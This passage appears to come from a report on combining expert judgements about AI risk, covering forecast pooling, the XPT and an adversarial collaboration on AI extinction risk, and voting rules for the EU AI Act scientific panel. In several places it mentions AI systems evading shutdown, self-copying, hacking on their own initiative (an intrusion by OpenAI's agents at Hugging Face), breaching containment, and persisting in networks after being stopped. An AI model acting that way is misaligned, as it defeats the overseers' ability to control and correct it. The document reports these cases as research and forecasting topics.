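For comparison, a forecaster who answered 36% to every question would have scored 0.230. The age of the forecasts mattered more than the choice between the simple formulas. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean's score by 0.016, while switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds improved the score by only 0.006 to 0.008.

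Sevilla chose the extremising factors in the table, 1.55 and 1.50, after seeing how the questions had turned out, which overstates the method's accuracy. However, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor needed no such fitting and scored the same when Sevilla used a baseline of 50%. It scored better, at 0.106, with a baseline of 36%, the share of questions whose answer was yes. Forecasters could not have known that exact share in advance, although Sevilla found it was fairly stable over time.

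These rankings may not hold for AI catastrophes. If a rare event does not happen, the formula that gave the lowest probability scores best, even if that probability was far too low. On Metaculus, more than a third of the events happened, so a formula that underestimated probabilities would often have scored poorly.

The forecasters may also make different kinds of error. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) analyses pooling methods in terms of bias, information and noise. Extremising helps a group whose members hold separate information and are too cautious as a result, but it makes a shared bias worse. For example, the domain experts' forecast for Mathematical Olympiad gold was already far too low at 8.6%, and extremising it by 1.5 from a baseline of 50% would have lowered it to 2.8%.

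Tournament results therefore support using the geometric mean of odds for a panel's questions about the next year or two, with modest extremising if the panel's record shows that its combined answers are underconfident. They do not show that 1.7% is a better estimate of existential risk than 10.1%.

### Averaging ranges or whole distributions

When experts estimate a quantity, such as economic growth, organisers can combine either the ends of their ranges or their whole probability distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, illustrate the danger of averaging the ends, which are quantiles. If one expert is 90% sure that the answer lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6. This range is as narrow as either expert's, but it covers values that both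 consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps about half of the probability near each expert's range.

The methods can also give different central estimates. Cooke and colleagues describe two experts with skewed distributions whose medians are 1 and 9. The average of the medians is 5, but the median of the averaged distribution is 3. In the 49 studies of the classical model, the median of the averaged distribution was typically more accurate.

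Some evidence favors combining percentiles instead. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for their main results in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and cite research suggesting that it may be more accurate. Both findings could be right for different groups of experts. If each expert's range is well calibrated, averaging the distributions tends to make the combined range too wide. If the experts are overconfident, as most were in the studies that used Cooke's classical model, the extra width corrects some of their error.

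Karger and colleagues also averaged whole distributions to study disagreement. They asked economists to forecast average annual US economic growth over the five years to 2030. The median economist put the 10th percentile at 1.0% and the 90th at 4.0%, while in the averaged distribution they were 0.7% and 4.6%. If AI progress is rapid, the 90th percentile rises to 5.5% for the median economist and 6.4% in the averaged distribution. A government that wants to prepare for unusually fast growth would miss part of the range if it saw only the median percentiles.

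### The surprisingly popular answer

If a few experts know something the others do not, averaging may give their view too little weight. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on combining forecasts, cites work by Prelec and colleagues (2017) and two later teams on why such "contrarian minorities" should get more weight. Organisers using this approach ask everyone for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one more people give than the group predicted.

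The researchers successfully tested this approach on general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% of people answer Philadelphia and 35% answer Harrisburg, the correct answer. Those who say Philadelphia expect 80% of people to agree with them. Those who say Harrisburg know that Philadelphia is a common mistake and expect 75% of people to make it. On average, the group predicts that 78% will say Philadelphia and 22% will say Harrisburg. Harrisburg's actual share of 35% is higher than predicted, so the method selects it even though most people answered Philadelphia.

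The method selects an informed minority's answer when the minority understands what the majority believes but the majority does not know what the minority has seen. Suppose the organisers of an AI panel ask whether any model has evaded monitoring in a government test, and 30% of members say yes because they have read an unpublished report. They expect only 20% of the panel to say yes, and the other members expect 10%. The average prediction is 13%, below the actual 30%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. Reciprocal scoring uses the same kind of prediction, but would reward the informed members for guessing what their uninformed colleagues will say.

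The method helps much less with a long-standing dispute about existential risk. The two camps know each other's arguments, so all 20 members might correctly predict an even split, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular. A false rumour that only a few people have heard could produce the same pattern as genuine inside knowledge. Researchers can check the answers to general-knowledge questions, but a panel often can't check its own. The chair should therefore ask the members who gave a surprisingly popular answer what they know before the panel adopts their view.

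### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

If all 20 members of another panel said 10.06%, their mean would equal that of the two camps, and an official who saw only "10%" could not tell which panel produced it. The united panel's members agree that the risk is about one in ten, whereas nobody in the two camps believes this. The value of further research also differs. If a decisive test showed which camp had the right model, the two-camp panel's estimate would move to either 20% or 0.12%. The united panel has no rival models to test, at least none that can be seen in its answers.

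For quantities, organisers can show the difference by splitting the total variance of the averaged distribution into two parts:

Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The variance within each forecast is 1. Each mean is one point from their average of 3%, so the variance between the forecasts is also 1. The total variance is 2, half from the economists' own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

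Karger and colleagues used this approach in their survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists and 52 AI experts from industry and policy. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economy in each case. They also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a distribution to each person's answers, inferred a joint distribution for slow and moderate progress, and split the variance by scenario and by forecaster.

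For economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the shares of the total variance were:

| Source of variance | Uncertainty within each economist's forecast | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given AI scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between the scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

About 84% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty and 16% from disagreement among them. Nearly all of the disagreement was about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI rather than how fast AI would progress. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that disputes about AI's economic effects were mainly about its capabilities.

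The economists disagreed about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median growth forecast was 2.6% for moderate progress and 3.3% for rapid progress, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to expected growth. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%. A finance ministry would therefore learn more from asking these economists how quickly companies will adopt AI than from asking them to refine their forecasts of AI progress.

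Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI. Each scenario combined many abilities, from research to robotics, so two economists could imagine different systems when they forecast growth under "rapid" progress. Karger and colleagues accept this, but think the effect was small because participants' written explanations described fairly similar systems. The researchers also capped growth at 10% in the averaged distribution, which reduces the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth.

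Disagreement among experts matters more for some long-term questions. In forecasts of the share of American adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, it accounted for about 40% of the variance for economists and 62% for AI experts. An official who saw only the AI experts' median forecast of 60% would not know that most of the spread around it came from disagreement.

The same calculation works for a yes-or-no event, where the variance of one expert's forecast is p(1 − p). For the two camps, these variances average 0.0806, and the variance between the experts' probabilities is 0.0099. Disagreement therefore makes up only 11% of the total, although the camps' probabilities differ by a factor of 167. Most of the variance comes from the worried camp's uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen. For rare risks, experts can disagree greatly even when disagreement makes up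 a small share of the variance, so organisers also need to look at the individual probabilities.

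## Discussion between experts who disagree

Discussion can improve experts' estimates, whereas a formula can only combine them. Experts can share evidence, find mistakes in one another's reasoning, or discover that they understood the question differently. But discussion can also bring them closer to agreement without making their estimates more accurate.

### What discussion adds and what it spoils

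Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

Groups often fail to bring out what only one member knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers divided the facts among the members, only 18% did, although each group had all the facts between them. Li Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer.

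People also shift their estimates towards other people's without hearing any reasons. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) had 144 students estimate facts about geography and crime five times in a row. Some saw the others' answers between attempts. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole was hardly more accurate.

Rank affects whose answer a group adopts. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Torrance gave puzzles to three-man bomber crews. Crews adopted the right answer more than nine times in ten when the pilot had it, but less than two-thirds of the time when the gunner, the most junior member, had it.

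When everyone leans the same way at the start, discussion tends to push them further in that direction. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) asked about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss topics including a climate treaty. Each group contained people from only one city. In private answers afterwards, the Boulder groups favoured the treaty more than before and the Colorado Springs groups favoured it less. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

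When experts give their first estimates privately, as in the Delphi and IDEA methods, rank and other people's estimates influence them less. This does little for a panel whose members all start on the same side, because that panel needs members from the other side.

### The persuasion stages of the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought both sides together online. Participants discussed their forecasts with their own side before they met the other, which gave each side time to develop its case but risked making its views more extreme, as happened in the Colorado experiment. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasons and correct predictions of other participants' forecasts.

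According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds, even among the most active. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

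Several participants gave explanations in comments on the institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and lost motivation as everything took longer than expected. Feedback often arrived more than a week later, by which time they had forgotten the details. They said the team felt like "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and that a group of three to five people would have been more engaging. Another participant doubted that anyone changes their mind about such complex subjects in comment threads, and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn.

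One commenter put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so the experts who stayed to the end may have been unusual. Some who stayed were also not ready to argue their case. Peter McCluskey, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten smart people thought recent advances were hype. He was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed with them.

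### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

If fatigue and poor communication were the main obstacles, a smaller project with live conversation should have brought the two sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the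 project. In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

The project ran for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in when online exchanges became combative.

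The estimates barely moved:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited either the prospect of regulation or the reaction of politicians and the public to AI, which had grown since the release of GPT-4 that March. Therefore, only part of the small convergence came from the debate. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

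The two groups mostly understood each other. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the other side's own. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one notable gap: the sceptics left out the first argument on the worried group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

This is fairly strong evidence that more hours and better moderation do not remove the disagreement. It is weaker evidence about experts in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already taken part in one tournament designed to persuade them. A panel with more members who hold intermediate views might converge more.

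### The cruxes they found

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all to be answered by the end of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if it happened. The organisers then calculated the risk estimate these answers implied if the event did not happen.

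These are some of the results, with the worried group's median first and the sceptics' second:

| Event by the end of the decade | Chance that it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
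| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not fit together exactly.

The first question did most to bring the camps together. It refers to METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a group with similar aims. To see how much the question would help, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every worried participant and looked at the middle pair, who were given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

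If the testers find these abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If they do not, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would drop to 19.4%, so the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 22.2%, so the expected gap is:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The gap would fall by one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, or 5.35% less disagreement, apparently because they measured disagreement with a logarithmic score. Either way, about 95% of the gap would remain.

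Even that small convergence depends on whose probabilities one uses. By Yael's own, Yael's estimate after seeing the evidence will average 22.9%, the same as now, because people who expect evidence to lower their estimate should lower it now. By Blake's, the evidence will probably reassure Yael, whose estimate will fall to 21.1% on average. Both expect their own estimates to stay the same on average, and only Blake expects the gap to narrow.

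By the same logic, a sceptic cannot expect a large change of mind, however good the question is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Trust was another obstacle. If alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, became much less worried, the median worried participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Each side's most informative question for this decade was whether people who already thought like them would change their minds. A government that tries to settle the dispute with a report from experts whom only one side trusts will probably persuade only that side.

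These forecasts are also unstable. The organisers asked twice how two AI disasters of increasing size would affect the risk. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said that such events would raise it to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than the group's original estimate.

### A crux that has been answered

The mathematics question now has an answer, about four years early. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, or an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize Problem. AI would count as responsible if prompts to an AI system had produced the key pieces of a solution.

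In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds, as Scientific American reported. This was a Millennium problem (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. This hypothesis is also a Millennium problem (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians checked it with several programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

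By the participants' own forecasts, the Riemann proof should change their estimates of the risk very little. The median worried participant expected to put the risk at 20% if such a proof appeared and 23.8% if it did not, and the sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. Williams nevertheless asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", which few people on either side would have considered it in 2023.

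The sceptics had given this event twice the probability that the worried group had. On the Mathematical Olympiad, the XPT's experts had made more accurate forecasts than its superforecasters. One question answered in ten minutes proves little about either group, but it is a reason not to assume that the people who fear AI most always expect the fastest progress.

People may also react differently from how they predicted. Worried participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because politicians had started to pay attention. Panel organisers should therefore ask the same people for new estimates after an event like the Riemann proof.

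The METR question stays open until 31 December 2030, and its wording could cause trouble. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post asked what evading shutdown means. It could mean renting servers from several cloud companies and restarting whenever one copy goes down, or it could require breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. Another question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system if it seeks power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face seems to fit that behaviour, but it is less clear whether pausing an agent for repairs would count as disabling it.

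### What still divides the two camps

Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks to still need people, robotics to progress slowly and businesses to take time to adopt new systems.

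They also disagreed about what goals AI would develop. Worried participants argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reasons to take resources from people or stop them from interfering. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no evidence that it was likely. They also thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that society would react to early signs of danger.

Much of the gap concerns timing. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing:

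| When a bad outcome first happens | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the median worried participant saw a 40% chance of such an outcome and the median sceptic 30%. A government that asked only about extinction by 2100 would get estimates more than a hundred times apart and miss how close the two camps are over the longer period. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response, because both were far too high.

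Some disagreements were about which kinds of argument to trust, not about AI. Sceptics said extinction was unlikely because it would require a long chain of events, and worried participants said the same about survival. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the worried group puts more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics rely more on how slowly the world has usually changed.

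The two groups' different styles of reasoning may come from the positions they were defending. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to the historical record. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also objected that the study covered only AI, so it cannot show how either group reasons about other subjects.

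### Common ground without a common forecast

Experts can agree on a good deal without agreeing on a forecast. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* take rival views of AI's long-run future. In a joint essay for Asterisk in late 2025, the two sides kept those views but agreed that nobody has solved AI alignment and that people should not hand AI systems control of critical infrastructure. Both supported more transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to become better at tracking what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that it would be bad if a company secretly set off a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, and that governments should watch for signs of it.

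Agreement on a policy between experts who otherwise disagree may be more useful to a government than a compromise probability. An official can act on shared support for auditing without deciding whether AI will transform the world by 2030 or much later. Such agreement also deserves more weight than agreement among allies, because each side has reason to look for flaws in the other's proposals.

### Agreeing, or finding what would settle the matter

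A chair who wants agreement asks the experts which figure they can all accept. The discussion then succeeds if their estimates move closer together, so the easiest way for an expert to help is to give in. Seeking agreement works well when experts differ because of wording or missing facts. In the earlier IDEA example, most of the gap between estimates disappeared once the experts agreed on what to count as one case.

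If experts have the same facts and still disagree, the chair can ask each of them what they expect to see if they are right. The experts do not need to change their estimates. The meeting should produce a list of tests, with each expert's forecast for every possible outcome.

Suppose two members of a panel disagree about whether AI agents will cause a cyberattack costing at least €1 billion by the end of 2028. Expert A says 30% and expert B says 3%. A government laboratory could test within a month whether current agents can keep running in a copy of a real network after someone tries to stop them. In this invented case, the experts answer as follows:

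| | Chance that the agents succeed | Risk if they succeed | Risk if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 45% | 7.5% |
| Expert B | 10% | 21% | 1% |

The two experts' estimates are now 27 points apart. If the agents succeeded, the gap would fall to 24 points and both experts would be clearly worried. If the agents failed, it would fall to 6.5 points. Averaging the two estimates would have produced a figure of 16.5% but given the government no reason to run the test.

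This question has a better crux than the ones about 2100 because the test comes soon, bears directly on the harm, and both experts would interpret the result in much the same way. The adversarial collaboration had to link events before 2030 to a catastrophe up to 70 years later, and most of the disagreement was about the years in between. Panels can therefore expect this method to help more with decisions about the next year or two.

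The method also needs a judge whom both sides accept, since neither camp put much weight on the other's authorities. The experts should agree on the test, the judge and what each result would mean before the laboratory starts, or the losing side can always say that the test measured the wrong thing. They should also write down their forecasts separately, because otherwise everyone may adopt a senior member's reading of the result.

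## Voting and majority rules

A panel can average its members' probabilities, but sending a regulator a warning is a yes-or-no decision, so the panel needs a rule for how many members must agree. The European Commission has already set this rule in law for the EU AI Act Scientific Panel. A simple majority of the panel's members must agree to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose model, while only a third need to back a request for information from a company. With 60 members, that means 31 votes for an alert and 20 for a request.

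### What an alert triggers

The European Commission's *Article 90*, an online edition of that part of the AI Act, says the panel may issue an alert only if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. A model meets those conditions if, for example, it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The alert must name a contact at the company and give the facts and the panel's reasons.

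Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to use its powers or close the alert. The Office can delay the start of this period by asking for more information. The limit covers only the decision on whether to act, so an investigation can take much longer. If the Office refuses a request for information, it must give the panel its reasons, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert.

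If the Office acts, it can begin by asking the company for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* provides for fines if the answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The Office can also test the model, and *Article 92* lets the Commission demand access to it, including the source code. The strongest measures are in *Article 93*, which lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk, which brings duties such as reporting serious incidents.

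A request for information has narrower effects. The rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a task, submits the request, and the AI Office decides within two weeks whether it is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may see the company's answers. If the panel later votes on an alert based on those answers, as few as three of the 60 voters may have read them.

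Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its full enforcement powers began a year later. But the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months the panel had no members to vote on alerts.

The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026 mention no qualified alert. After the October meeting on loss of control, the panel instead contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment. Because the Office can make such requests without an alert, the panel can influence an inquiry without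 voting.

### How absent members count

The majority is of all the panel's members, not of those who vote. Anyone who is ill, busy or silent therefore has the same effect as someone who votes against the alert:

| Members voting | Share who must support an alert | Share who must support a request |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52% | 33% |
| 50 | 62% | 40% |
| 40 | 78% | 50% |
| 31 | 100% | 65% |
| 30 | Impossible | 67% |

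The same applies to members who step aside because of a conflict of interest. If ten members recused themselves from a vote on a company, the other 50 would still need 31 votes. This makes it harder to issue an alert about a company with many ties to the panel.

The panel's rules of procedure could change this. The regulation says they must cover voting, "including through silence procedure". In a silence procedure, a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline, so not replying helps it pass. The rules should say whether the panel can use this procedure for alerts, because silence from a majority of members is much weaker evidence than 31 yes votes.

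The European Commission must publish the rules, but its page on the panel did not include them when it was updated on 5 November 2026. The separate Advisory Forum adopted its own rules on 16 November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

### When a majority is wiser than its members

The best-known argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

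0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

According to the Condorcet jury theorem, majority votes become more accurate as a group grows, provided that the question has a correct answer, each voter is right more often than not, and the voters' errors are independent. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of eleven is right 75% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as voters are added. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding voters makes the result worse.

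If all 60 members of the EU panel met these conditions and were right 60% of the time, at least 31 would vote for an alert about a dangerous model 92.5% of the time. They would wrongly issue an alert about a safe model 4.4% of the time. In this example, attendance matters far more than a few percentage points of individual accuracy. If 15 members were absent, the chance of an alert about a dangerous model would fall to 14%, because the other 45 would still need 31 votes.

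Shared errors limit how accurate a larger panel can be. Suppose members usually judge models correctly 65% of the time, but in one case in five a misleading test lowers everyone's accuracy to 40%. Each member is then right 60% of the time on average. A very large panel would be right in nearly all the normal cases and wrong in nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy could never rise much above 80%. The EU's limits on access to company information create this risk, because if the rapporteur and contributors misread a document, the other members may all repeat the mistake.

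### A majority for every reason but not for the alert

Even well-informed members can produce a contradictory result if they vote on the reasons as well as the conclusion. Suppose the EU panel agrees that it should issue an alert only if a model is dangerous and the company's safeguards are weak. The members divide into three equal groups:

| Members | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards weak? | Issue an alert? |
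|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 20 | No | Yes | No |
| **Votes in favour** | **40** | **40** | **20** |

Two-thirds of the panel accept each reason, yet two-thirds oppose the alert, even though no member is inconsistent. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because they first noticed it in courts, where several judges may decide both the separate points of law and the verdict.

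The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered groups that judge two claims and whether both are true. They proved that no procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers while meeting three conditions:

- It works for any combination of views that the members might consistently hold.
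- It counts every member equally.
- It decides each claim by the same rule, using only the members' judgements on that claim.

A panel can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these requirements. For instance, majority voting works if the members' views are similar enough. If discussion persuaded the last 20 members in the table that the model was dangerous, 60 members would vote that it was dangerous, 40 that its safeguards were weak and 40 for the alert. A panel could also stop counting everyone equally and let cybersecurity specialists decide whether the safeguards are weak.

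Another option is to vote only on the reasons and derive the answer from them. In the example, this would produce an alert, while a direct vote on the alert would not. Voting on the reasons is much more accurate if each member is right about each claim 60% of the time and their errors on the two claims are independent. When both claims are true, both get at least 31 votes 86% of the time. But on average only 36% of members correctly accept both claims, so a direct vote produces an alert less than 1% of the time. Voting on the reasons produces slightly more false alarms, with a rate of about 4% when exactly one of the claims is true.

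This method gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the reasons. A chair who split "the safeguards are weak" into three claims, all of which had to be true, could change the outcome even if no expert changed their mind.

A panel can also leave some claims undecided by requiring a larger majority. With two reasons and one conclusion, it must require more than two-thirds of the vote for either a yes or a no. In the table, 40 of the 60 members accept each reason and 40 reject the alert, so a threshold of exactly two-thirds would have the panel accept both reasons and still reject the alert. If the panel needed 41 votes, it would take no position on any of the three.

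Under EU law, the alert in this example fails because it has only 20 of the 31 votes it needs. But 20 members are just enough to support a request for information about the safeguards, if a rapporteur is already working on a relevant task. The company's answers could then persuade some of the other members. The panel should also record the votes on each reason, because an official who hears only that the alert failed by 40 votes to 20 would not know that 40 members consider the model dangerous.

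The AI Act's two grounds for an alert can cause the opposite problem. Suppose 20 members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk, 15 others think only that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, and 25 accept neither ground. The alert passes with 35 votes, although a majority rejects each ground. The choice of ground matters because the Act specifically mentions alerts about a concrete risk as an occasion for the AI Office to test a model. The panel should therefore vote on each ground separately before it votes on the alert.

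### Voting in turn or all at once

If members vote aloud in turn, the early votes can influence the later ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new medicines. Members used to announce their votes one at a time. In 2007 the FDA began moving to simultaneous voting, so that members vote without knowing how their colleagues voted. They then explain their votes.

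In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used a statistical model of individual votes in these committees to separate members' own judgements from the influence of earlier votes. They found evidence of herding when members voted in turn.

A simple calculation shows how much damage herding could do. Suppose each member's own evidence is right 60% of the time, and members give every earlier vote as much weight as their own evidence. If the first two agree, the third follows them even when their own evidence points the other way, and so does everyone else. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. Two members are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so the panel ends up right with a probability of:

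0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69%

In this model, a panel of 60 members who vote in turn is hardly more accurate than a panel of five or six, because almost everyone copies the first few members. If the 60 voted independently, they would issue a justified alert 92.5% of the time. Real experts probably copy one another much less, so the calculation gives an extreme case rather than an estimate for the FDA.

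The FDA evidence warrants caution. Members heard the same presentations, so late voters may have agreed with early ones because the evidence was clear. Nobody can observe how a late voter would have voted if they had gone first, so any estimate of herding depends on the model's assumptions. The FDA also changed its rules on conflicts of interest around the time it changed its voting procedure, and the committees considered different medicines before and after the voting change. Following an earlier voter can also be sensible if that person knows more about the subject.

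Members can also still influence one another during the discussion before a simultaneous vote. But simultaneous voting is easy to run, and members can explain their reasons before or after the vote. A panel on AI risks could collect votes electronically and reveal them only when everyone has answered.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but raises more false alarms. If the EU panel's 60 members all voted independently and were right 60% of the time, different thresholds would give these results:

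| Votes needed | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Less than 0.01% | 88% |
| 28 | 1.3% | 18% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| 40 | 82% | Less than 0.01% |

The best threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with raising a false alarm. Suppose half of the models that come to a vote are dangerous. A 20-vote threshold is better than a 31-vote threshold only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. A 40-vote threshold is better than a 31-vote one only if a false alarm is about 17 times as bad as a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 28.

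These calculations support the EU's decision to set different thresholds for the two actions. An unnecessary request for information creates some work for the company and the AI Office, and the Office can refuse it. A mistaken alert may do more harm to the company's reputation, and frequent mistakes may make officials take later alerts less seriously. The Commission justified the majority requirement by pointing to an alert's possible implications for the company. Still, an alert only starts an inquiry, which the Office can close within two weeks, while a missed danger could cause serious harm. This makes a threshold above 31 hard to justify and is a good reason not to count absent members as opponents.

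The exact figures would change if members shared the same errors, because a 45–15 vote might then be only slightly stronger evidence than a 31–29 vote.

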